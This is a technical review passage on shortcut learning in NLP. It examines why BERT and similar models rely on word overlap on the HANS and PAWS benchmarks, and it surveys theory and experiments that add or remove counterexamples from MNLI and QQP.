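Reliance on word overlap would explain the scores on HANS and PAWS, but so could other causes. The overlap explanation is an instance of a broader theory from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks in vision, language and game playing occur because the networks learn shortcuts. These are decision rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

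### Shortcuts, overfitting and the intended solution

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they work:

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data of the same kind | Data of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended solution | works | works | works |

Overfitting cannot be the main reason for the HANS results. A model that had only memorised the MNLI training pairs would do badly on new MNLI pairs, but BERT gets about 84% of those right. On the shortcut account, the models generalise to the unfamiliar sentences in HANS, but with the wrong rule.

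Geirhos and colleagues showed how this can happen in a toy experiment, in which they trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly labelled new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when location no longer predicted shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pictures don't indicate that people intend the network to use shape.

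Unlike the toy data, MNLI contains some counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, so the intended rule fits the training data slightly better than the heuristic does. A shortcut explanation of the HANS results therefore has to account for why a network would still learn the heuristic.

### Three claims about the overlap heuristic

Applied to HANS, the explanation consists of three claims:

1. Word overlap is easy to extract from the input, and easier than sentence structure.
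2. The overlap heuristic is nearly always right in training.
3. The training loss therefore gives the network little reason to learn anything beyond the heuristic.

"Nearly always" is a slight exaggeration, since the heuristic is wrong on 11% of the MNLI pairs it covers. But McCoy and colleagues argued that these counterexamples are probably too rare to prevent a network from using the heuristic. The 261 counterexamples are 0.07% of the training set, so a model that got only these wrong would have a training accuracy of 99.93%.

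Networks minimise the loss and not the error rate, so it is worth repeating the calculation for the loss. Suppose a model knows only that a pair overlaps fully, and treats "neutral" and "contradiction" as one label. The best it can do is to give "entailment" a probability of 89% on all 2,419 such pairs. Averaged over the whole training set, this costs

$$\frac{2{,}419}{392{,}702}\times\left(-0.892\ln 0.892-0.108\ln 0.108\right)\approx 0.002$$

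For comparison, giving equal probability to all three labels gives a loss of 1.10 per pair. Perfect knowledge of syntax would therefore barely reduce the model's loss on these pairs.

The saving is larger if the model is overconfident. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1% on each of the 261 counterexamples, their combined loss is about 1,200, as much as the loss on some 120,000 pairs that the model labels correctly with 99% confidence. The counterexamples can therefore influence the model considerably late in training, when the loss on most other pairs is small. This may be why, in the experiment by Tu and colleagues, accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments kept rising after overall accuracy had levelled off. But a network with 110 million weights can also reduce this loss by memorising the 261 pairs, which would not help it on HANS.

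A network can achieve a low loss without using syntax, but the intended rule has an even lower loss, so the loss argument doesn't establish that the network will use word overlap. The shortcut-learning explanation therefore depends heavily on the claim that overlap is easier to extract than syntax.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the ease of learning a rule to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. They also write that networks always learn the easiest solution. This claim is circular if "easiest" just means whatever the network learned, so it needs an independent measure of ease.

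### Simplicity and availability

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure the simplicity of a feature (a property of the input that can help predict the label) geometrically, as the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. If positive examples have values above zero and negative examples have values below, one piece is enough. If one class has values near zero and the other has values on both sides, the boundary needs two pieces. They call this second arrangement a 3-slab. More generally, a $k$-slab has $k$ alternating regions and needs $k-1$ pieces.

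Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units and inputs with $d$ coordinates. The first coordinate predicts the label perfectly with one cut, the second predicts it perfectly as a 3-slab, and the rest are noise. They prove that after a few steps of gradient descent the network very probably has a tiny test error, and that the weights from the first two coordinates to each hidden unit satisfy

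$$|w_1|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{h}},\qquad |w_2|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dh}\,\log d}\right)$$

With many coordinates, the second weight is negligible compared with the first. Although both features are equally predictive, the network solves the task with the simple one and barely changes its weights for the other.

In that theorem, using the complex feature would not improve the network's accuracy. A further experiment is closer to MNLI because the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several complex 7-slab features allowed 100%. Shah and colleagues trained six networks of different sizes on these data, and all reached only 94 to 95% on test data. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%, so they were not using the complex features at all. When trained on data without the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and reached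 100%.

A feature can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, the intended feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed almost none. Hermann and colleagues also prove, for very wide two-layer networks and under simplifying assumptions, that availability biases a nonlinear network but not a linear one.

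These results make it plausible that a network would use a slightly worse rule because it is easier. It is uncertain how far they apply to BERT. Both groups worked with synthetic data and images, and Shah and colleagues trained their networks from random weights. Neither measure of ease applies directly to sentence pairs, because overlap is not a coordinate of BERT's input and BERT has to compute it by comparing words. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work on simplicity bias lacked a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

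### Extractability after pre-training

How easily a pre-trained model can use a feature should depend on what it learned in pre-training. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, starting from the HANS results. Other researchers had used BERT's internal representations to identify which word in a sentence names the doer of an action and which names the recipient, with over 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues asked why a model would use a weak feature when its representations already contain a better one.

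Their setting has a target feature $t$, which determines the label, and a spurious feature $s$, which usually occurs together with $t$ in training. The evidence against $s$ is the share of training examples that have $s$ without $t$:

$$\text{counterexample rate}=\frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

To measure how hard a feature is to extract, they train a classifier to detect it and calculate the feature's minimum description length (MDL). This is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who has the inputs and learns to predict the values as they arrive. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. They hypothesise that a model needs fewer counterexamples to adopt $t$ when $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$ is higher.

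They first trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned the right rule even when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious one. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers are equal, the target's MDL was about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples contradicted the spurious rule.

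The second experiment fine-tuned pre-trained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features, such as a verb that agrees with its subject (target) and a singular noun before the verb (spurious). For each pair, they found the lowest counterexample rate at which the model was almost perfect. The rank correlation between this rate and the MDL ratio was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained transformer. When the target feature was easier to extract, the models used it even without counterexamples in training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the work to models that learn from rewards and found the same bias.

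This is the best theoretical support for the overlap explanation, since it uses BERT, real fine-tuning and a measure of ease that does not depend on which rule the model learns. It is still indirect, because the task was judging grammaticality rather than inference, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown the relationship to be causal. The lowest nonzero rate of counterexamples they tried was 0.1%, slightly above MNLI's 0.07%. That is two counterexamples in their training sets of about 2,000 sentences, while MNLI has 261. They kept the size of the training set roughly constant, so their results do not show whether the rate or the number of counterexamples matters.

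### Competency problems

The theories so far explain why a network might use overlap if the training data permit it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain why the data are likely to permit it. They start from the idea that understanding a sentence means combining its parts, so no simple feature should reveal the label alone. They call a task a competency problem if, for two labels and every feature $x_i$,

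$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=0.5$$

They then model the habits of the people who create the data. Suppose a person starts from unbiased examples, but discards those that have the feature and the label 0 with probability $r_i$. All the examples with label 1 remain, but only a share $1-r_i$ of those with label 0, so in the finished dataset

$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+(1-r_i)}=\frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

The formula does not include dataset size, so collecting more examples in the same way does not change the bias and only makes it easier to detect statistically.

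Gardner and colleagues mostly apply this to single words, but it also works for overlap. The 89% in MNLI corresponds to $r_i=0.88$, as if crowdworkers had discarded seven out of eight non-entailed hypotheses that used only the premise's words. If MNLI were ten times larger, it would contain about 2,600 counterexamples, but the heuristic would still be right 89% of the time. Whether that would help depends on whether the rate or the number of counterexamples matters, which Lovering and colleagues left open.

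Gardner and colleagues also found that models pick up quite weak correlations. For each SNLI label, they took the 50 words with the strongest statistical association and the 50 with the weakest, and gave each word alone to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The strongly associated words raised the probability of their label more than the weakly associated words did, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Many were ordinary, such as "there" and "near". One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

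Their conclusion that all such correlations are spurious is a view about what a test of language understanding should measure. In ordinary text, a sentence made only of words from a true passage may well be true more often than not, and a program that labels ordinary text should take that into account. HANS applies the stricter standard to overlap, since exactly half of its fully overlapping pairs are entailments and overlap alone therefore doesn't predict the label.

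### Rival explanations

BERT may fail on HANS because it lacks the necessary syntactic information. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) call this the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. If it is correct, a model would need many examples to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, and this would help little with other constructions. Some evidence from simple sentences counts against the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues note that the version of BERT they used had done well in tests of subject-verb agreement, which require finding the subject, yet got 0% on HANS pairs with subject and object swapped. They think it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI erased the information. This argument is weaker for constructions that are rarer or harder to parse.

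Min and colleagues' alternative is the Missed Connection Hypothesis, that BERT represents the syntax but has not learned to use it for inference. If so, a few counterexamples should be enough to teach it this use, and counterexamples from one construction should help with others. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) makes the same distinction, between learning to represent a linguistic feature and learning that it matters. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is compatible with the shortcut account and in effect completes it. On this view, the model uses overlap because nothing in fine-tuning has made it use the syntax it already represents. Min and colleagues' two hypotheses could also each be true of different constructions.

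A third possibility is that several rules fit MNLI almost equally well and the model learns one of them by chance. The loss calculation makes this plausible, because such a small difference in loss could matter less than the classifier's random starting weights or the order of the training examples. If so, runs that differ only in their seed should score about the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS.

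Even if chance affects which rule a model learns, some rules may be more likely than others. Gardner and colleagues describe a related problem using sensitivity, the number of single changes to an input that would change its label. A random sample seldom contains two inputs that differ in only one respect, so it does not show how sensitive the correct rule is. A learning method that favours simple rules will then tend to learn one that is not sensitive enough. For example, swapping subject and object often changes the label of an inference pair, but MNLI rarely contains both versions. On this view, most runs would still ignore word order.

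HANS and PAWS might also be harder than MNLI and QQP. Difficulty should cause errors on both labels, as it did for the crowdworkers on HANS, but the early models made nearly all their errors on non-entailments. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain the 2019 results, though it could contribute to a low score caused mainly by something else.

The last rival is a shift in the model's preference for one label. Write the model's log-odds as

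$$\log\frac{p(\text{entailment})}{p(\text{non-entailment})}=f(x)+b$$

where $f(x)$ depends on the particular pair and $b$ is a general tendency towards "entailment" on this kind of input. If $b$ is large, the model answers "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS, whether or not it checks for overlap. Lowering $b$ raises accuracy on the inconsistent examples and reduces it on the consistent ones, without making the model any better at telling them apart. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, the most successful change to the training data did raise one accuracy and lower the other, so this possibility deserves attention whenever a method seems to improve HANS scores. It cannot fully explain the early PAWS-QQP results, where the models ranked paraphrases hardly better than chance and no value of $b$ would have helped.

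The explanations make different predictions for the main kinds of experiment:

| Explanation | Adding a few hundred counterexamples from one construction | Repeating training with new seeds | Using a model with better pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap shortcut, with syntax represented but not connected to the task | Large gain on inconsistent examples, including other constructions | Low scores in every run | Gain if syntax becomes easier to extract relative to overlap |
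| Syntax not represented | Little gain, and hardly any on other constructions | Low scores in every run | Gain on the constructions that the new model represents |
| Several rules almost equally good | Large gain and less variation | Similar MNLI scores, very different HANS scores | Different odds for each rule |
| Harder test | Little gain | Errors on both labels in every run | Gain on both labels |
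| Shifted label preference | Gain on inconsistent examples, loss on consistent ones | The two accuracies move in opposite directions | No consistent gain in telling the labels apart |

Another test is to give less weight in training to pairs the heuristic already solves. This adds no new sentences, so it should help only if the model can represent the syntax and MNLI contains enough evidence that syntax matters. McCoy and colleagues see a sign of such evidence in SPINN, which was trained on the same pairs as DA and ESIM but did better on the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS.

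### Out-of-distribution scores and direct measures of shortcut use

A low score on out-of-distribution data does not by itself show that a model uses a shortcut. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined the connection for question answering, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a given passage. They compared ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. Five were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five.

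They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other question-answering datasets, the usual out-of-distribution test, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts. These shortcuts include choosing a phrase close to words from the question, or choosing the first person named in the passage when the question begins with "Who". For each shortcut, they split the SQuAD validation set into questions the shortcut solves and questions it does not, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. The table orders the models by their average rank over the five shortcuts, with the least reliant first. All figures are percentages.

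| Rank | Model | Average drop | SQuAD accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | NaturalQuestions accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ELECTRA-large | 3.61 | 89.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
| 2 | RoBERTa-large | 3.93 | 87.9 | 45.2 | 58.4 |
| 3= | T5-large | 4.65 | 86.1 | 46.4 | 67.8 |
| 3= | DeBERTa-v3-large | 4.07 | 89.3 | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| 5 | XLM-R-large | 4.83 | 84.7 | 42.3 | 44.1 |
| 6 | RoBERTa-base (downloaded) | 4.76 | 85.3 | 41.2 | 62.7 |
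| 7 | RoBERTa (distilled) | 5.00 | 86.2 | 41.7 | 64.6 |
| 8 | RoBERTa-base (newly trained) | 5.09 | 84.8 | 40.0 | 62.8 |
| 9 | ELECTRA-base | 5.19 | 84.2 | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| 10 | BERT-base | 7.15 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 45.9 |

Štefánik and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the shortcut ranking was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.76 for AdversarialQA and 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. For ordinary SQuAD accuracy it was 0.70, much higher than for SearchQA or NaturalQuestions. The best model on NaturalQuestions is T5-large, whose average drop is more than a quarter larger than ELECTRA-large's.

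Datasets can share shortcuts, so a shortcut can raise a model's score on a new dataset instead of lowering it. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on TriviaQA or SearchQA instead of SQuAD, its average reliance on the shortcuts they measured was about five times as high. Low scores can also have causes other than shortcuts. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions have unusual formats, with markers between sections of text or references inside the passage, and Štefánik and colleagues suspect that these datasets partly test how well a model handles the format.

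With only ten models, several of them closely related, small differences between the correlations mean little. For two unrelated rankings of ten, $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.25, so the contrast between 0.81 and 0.09 is more informative than that between 0.81 and 0.70. The shortcut measure also has problems, since questions that a shortcut does not solve may be harder for other reasons. A large part of the average also comes from a single shortcut, the expectation that an answer has a certain length. In Štefánik and colleagues' detailed results, that shortcut accounted for drops of 10 to 17%, while the one most similar to the overlap heuristic, which favours answers that share words with the question, accounted for a drop of at most 1.6% in any model.

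HANS and PAWS-QQP are better suited to detecting a shortcut than a dataset like NaturalQuestions, because researchers can compare a model's results on examples that are consistent with the shortcut and examples that are not. Štefánik and colleagues made a similar comparison, but both of their groups of questions came from the same source as the training data. MNLI's development set has too few counterexamples for a same-source comparison, but researchers can keep HANS as the test and vary the number of counterexamples in the training data.

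## Experiments that add or remove counterexamples in the training data

If BERT relies on word overlap because MNLI and QQP contain so few counterexamples, adding more should raise its accuracy on HANS and PAWS, and deleting the existing ones should lower it. Experiments have confirmed both predictions. However, models may not be learning syntax from the added pairs, because a set of counterexamples can contain another pattern that is easier to learn.

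### Adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI

McCoy and colleagues used the 30 HANS templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, none of them in HANS itself, and added them to MNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger. Trained on the combined set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM scored at least 99% on each, and SPINN at least 90%. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 84.4% with the extra pairs and 84.1% without them, but Decomposable Attention's fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

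HANS is therefore not simply too hard for BERT, but BERT could have learned the label of each template without learning anything more general. To check this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added pairs and testing the model on those six. The table compares BERT's percentage accuracy on the withheld templates with its accuracy after training on MNLI alone.

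| Construction | Not entailed: MNLI alone | Not entailed: withheld | Entailed: MNLI alone | Entailed: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun with a prepositional phrase | 25 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Noun with a relative clause | 18 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| "Probably" or "certainly" | 8 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after "said" or "remembered" | 22 | 98 | 99 | 43 |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
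| Main clause beside such a clause | 0 | 17 | 100 | 97 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 39 | 8 | 77 | 100 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

BERT succeeded in the first three rows, scoring at least 84% on both labels even though the added pairs contained neither version of the template. Its 100% on "unless" does not count as a success, since it also answered "non-entailment" to nearly all the sentences with "because".

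The last two rows show separate experiments in which McCoy and colleagues left one of the two labels out of the added passive examples. When BERT had seen only entailed passives in the added data, it labelled every non-entailed passive "entailment". When it had seen only non-entailed passives, it labelled every entailed one "non-entailment". It had apparently learned a new shortcut, associating the passive with whichever label came with it.

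BERT averaged 56% on the 15 non-entailed templates when the template being tested was withheld from training, compared with 12% after training on MNLI alone. On the 15 entailed templates, its average fell from 97% to 73%. So the added pairs helped with unfamiliar constructions, but much less than with familiar ones, where BERT scored 100%.

McCoy and colleagues also tested the BERT trained on all 30 templates on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparative sentences about which animal is nastier. Accuracy on the short non-entailments rose from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. They suspect that accuracy rose more on the short sentences because HANS sentences are short too. BERT still got all the entailments right, so it had not just become more reluctant to answer "entailment".

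### Adding PAWS pairs to QQP

Zhang and colleagues added the 11,988 training pairs of PAWS-QQP to QQP, which has about 30 times as many pairs, and retrained their six models. The results are percentages on PAWS-QQP.

| Model | Accuracy: QQP alone | Accuracy: with PAWS pairs | Ranking: QQP alone | Ranking: with PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 34.8 | 57.6 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
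| ESIM | 38.9 | 66.5 | 26.9 | 48.1 |
| DecAtt | 33.3 | 67.4 | 26.3 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 32.8 | 83.8 | 32.4 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 33.5 | 85.0 | 35.1 | 83.1 |

BERT's accuracy on QQP was 90.5% with or without the extra pairs in training. The bag-of-words model gained only one point on PAWS-QQP, so a model needs both the new labels and an architecture that can use them. Only DIIN and BERT beat the 72% accuracy from always answering "not a paraphrase".

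The gain for DecAtt (Decomposable Attention) is surprising because the model ignores word order. The two sentences in a PAWS-QQP pair usually have the same words, so DecAtt presumably learned which words tend to appear when a swap preserves the meaning. For example, the "vs" in "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" is a good clue that exchanging the cities won't change the meaning. BERT could use such clues too, but its ranking score is 32 points higher than DecAtt's, and its use of word order is the obvious explanation for most of that difference.

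Zhang and colleagues used DIIN to test whether the improvement carries over between Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. A random ranking would score about 28% on PAWS-QQP and 44% on PAWS-Wiki.

| Training data | Ranking score on PAWS-QQP (%) | Ranking score on PAWS-Wiki (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP, PAWS-Wiki and 30,397 more swapped Wikipedia pairs | 70.6 | 93.5 |
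| QQP, PAWS-QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 87.0 | 93.4 |

Transfer worked in both directions, though training on the same source as the test set worked better. The extra swapped pairs from Wikipedia raised the score on PAWS-QQP by 12 points, probably because PAWS-QQP consists entirely of swapped pairs. Some of what DIIN learned may therefore be specific to the way Zhang and colleagues generated the sentences. DIIN has no pre-trained language model, so these figures don't show how well BERT would transfer.

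### A few hundred inverted sentences

Thousands of added pairs can teach a model a construction from scratch, so they cannot separate a BERT that lacks syntactic information from one that has it but does not use it. Min and colleagues therefore added far fewer pairs, and made them from MNLI's own sentences so that they would not resemble HANS in vocabulary or style. They selected sentences in which a verb other than "be" or "have" links two full noun phrases, and applied two transformations:

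- Inversion swaps subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".
- Passivisation gives "16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection", which keeps the meaning.

To form a pair, Min and colleagues either kept the MNLI premise and transformed only the hypothesis, or discarded the premise and paired the hypothesis with its transformed version. They labelled inverted pairs "neutral", which is sometimes wrong, because "the buyer met the seller" probably implies "the seller met the buyer". They did not try to keep the sentences natural, and one example is "A lot of noise made the carriage". As a control, they shuffled the words of MNLI pairs and assigned random labels.

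BERT-base was fine-tuned for three passes over the data, with five runs per condition and 15 for the best method. The table gives percentage accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS. Without added pairs, accuracy averaged 28% over 100 runs.

| Added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with its own inversion | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| MNLI premise with inverted hypothesis | 7 | 40 | 44 |
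| Sentence with its own passive, true or false | 41 | 43 | 31 |
| MNLI premise with passive hypothesis | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Inversions and passives, each with its own source | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Shuffled words, random label | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84% throughout. The 405 inverted pairs amount to 0.1% of MNLI, and tripling their number brought almost no further gain. The best method also produces the purest counterexamples, because the two sentences in each pair share practically all their words. The other methods may have done less well because passives add words such as "by" and an MNLI premise often shares few words with its hypothesis.

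The next table adds accuracy on the entailed pairs, which would fall if BERT had become more likely to answer "non-entailment" in general. The gap is the percentage of entailed pairs that BERT labelled "entailment" minus the percentage of non-entailed pairs that it gave the same label. It equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 100. The table compares training with no added pairs to training with 1,215 added inverted pairs.

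| HANS pairs | Not entailed (%) | Entailed (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap) | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 41 → 75 |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 32 → 72 |
| Nouns joined by "and" (lexical overlap) | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 28 → 47 |
| Passives (lexical overlap) | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 1 → −20 |
| All subsequence pairs | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | 4 → 8 |
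| All constituent pairs | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | 12 → 15 |

BERT's accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps, which most resemble the added pairs, rose from 19% to 100%. BERT also became much better at telling true from false in the first three constructions, none of which occurs in the swaps. On the subsequence pairs, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often.

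Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented the syntax of most of these constructions and needed only a little extra training to use it. They make an exception for passives, which they think BERT may not represent well enough. But BERT could have produced a similar pattern of results by learning a cruder rule, which is to answer "non-entailment" whenever a noun moves from one side of the verb to the other. The nouns change sides in every inverted pair. A noun also changes sides in the non-entailed pairs of the first three rows, as in "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists".

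That rule would not help with subsequences or constituents, where the words keep their order, and it gives the wrong answer on passives. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", although both nouns change sides. In the non-entailed passives, both nouns keep their positions. If BERT had merely not learned how passives work, the gap should have stayed near zero, but it fell to −20. BERT did not follow the crude rule strictly, since it still got 67% of the entailed passives right. The experiment is good evidence that BERT had information about word order that it was not using for inference, but weaker evidence that it had learned to use sentence structure.

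Another way to separate the two hypotheses is to give BERT the structure directly. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, used a parser to convert each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of who did what to whom, and trained BERT-base on MNLI with these graphs as input. With only the graphs, written out as text, BERT got 74% on MNLI and 51% on HANS, where it labelled 98.3% of the pairs "entailment". With both graphs and sentences, it got 47 to 49% on HANS and labelled most pairs "non-entailment". Supplying the structure without changing the training pairs did not help, as expected if BERT fails to use structure because the pairs rarely require it. However, BERT had not been pre-trained on such graphs, so it may have processed them poorly.

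### Deleting counterexamples from MNLI

Tu and colleagues instead removed counterexamples from MNLI. They sorted its non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, deleted increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest share, and fine-tuned several models on the remaining data. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of random pairs.

Deleting high-overlap non-entailment examples lowered accuracy on HANS for every model, while deleting examples at random did not change it. Once 6.4% of the training data had been removed in this targeted way, most of the pre-trained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better.

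The deleted 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, but Tu and colleagues count only 727 non-entailments with complete overlap. About 97% of the deleted pairs were therefore not counterexamples in the strict sense, because their hypotheses contained at least one new word. Deleting them also made partial overlap a much better sign of entailment than it is in MNLI, and this stronger shortcut partly explains the low scores at 6.4%.

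Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, report a similar result for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, a newer and much larger model. They fine-tuned it on MNLI and then trained it further on up to 73,080 pairs written by another copy of Llama-2. In one version of this extra data, they selected pairs so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS dropped towards zero. The model's size and extensive pre-training did not prevent this drop, although the test was extreme, since overlap alone predicted whether each pair in the extra data was an entailment.

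Training on unselected synthetic pairs did not consistently make the model worse on HANS. Of the fully overlapping pairs in this data, 92% were entailments, hardly more than in MNLI itself, where Zhang and Pavlick counted 2,139 supporting pairs and 241 counterexamples. Their count is close to that of McCoy and colleagues, which supports the guess that the figure of 727 comes from looser word matching.

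### How many counterexamples, and how much training

Counterexamples in QQP seem to be less useful than those in MNLI, since pre-training improved scores on PAWS-QQP much less than on HANS. Tu and colleagues suspected that PAWS-like pairs are harder to learn from. They trained models directly on up to 11,990 pairs from either PAWS-QQP or HANS and tested each model on other pairs from the same set. All models soon reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose slowly and reached only about 90% with the full training set.

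The comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because the HANS training and test pairs came from the same 30 templates. But the slow progress on PAWS-QQP is informative on its own. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the ranking scores of BERT and DIIN reached 74% after 6,000 added pairs and were still rising at nearly 12,000. By comparison, QQP contains only 247 counterexamples.

Adding more counterexamples does not always improve generalisation. In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) kept the training set the same size and varied the share of positive examples that were paired with a nearly identical negative example. Across sentiment classification, relation extraction and keyword detection, performance on new data usually peaked when this share was 10 to 30%, then levelled off or declined.

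With 500 film reviews for training, BERT's accuracy on tweets rose from 70.2% to 77.0% when counterexamples made up 10% of the training data, but was 67.9% when they made up 90%. On a test set of minimally edited film reviews, accuracy was highest at 90%. A large share of counterexamples therefore helped most on a test that resembled them. If the same is true of HANS and PAWS, high scores after training on thousands of pairs from the same source as the test overstate how much the model has improved in general.

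Longer training improves accuracy on MNLI's own high-overlap non-entailments, and it also helps on HANS and PAWS-QQP. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT for 20 passes over the training data, its accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap non-entailments took more than 15 passes to approach zero, but the last part of that drop brought no visible gain on unseen pairs and may have been mostly memorisation.

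Training length is one likely reason published HANS scores for the same model differ. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% for BERT-base, while McCoy and colleagues' 2019 scores average about 55%. Low scores remain common. For example, *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4% for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base, with 9.5% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

### Training on several datasets at once

Tu and colleagues also tried to improve the models without writing any counterexamples. They trained one network on several datasets together, with a separate final classifier for each. They added SNLI, QQP and PAWS when MNLI was the main task, and MNLI, SNLI and HANS when QQP was the main task.

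| Model | HANS: one dataset (%) | HANS: several (%) | PAWS-QQP: one dataset (%) | PAWS-QQP: several (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 68.2 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

BERT's gain on HANS came mostly from the lexical overlap part, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on the subsequence part barely changed, at 53%. This matches the mix of counterexamples in MNLI, most of which are of the lexical overlap type.

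The gains came mostly from additional data other than the test sets, even though the test sets are full of counterexamples. Leaving out HANS lowered BERT's score on PAWS-QQP by 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Leaving out PAWS lowered the score on HANS by 3.6 points and leaving out QQP lowered it by 5.0, but scores varied by up to 3.7 points between runs, so it is uncertain which of the two mattered more. Counterexamples from one task apparently did little to reduce BERT's use of the overlap heuristic in the other.

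The most telling experiment deleted pairs from the training data while keeping all the datasets:

| Deleted pairs | BERT-base on PAWS-QQP (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2 |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0 |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3 |

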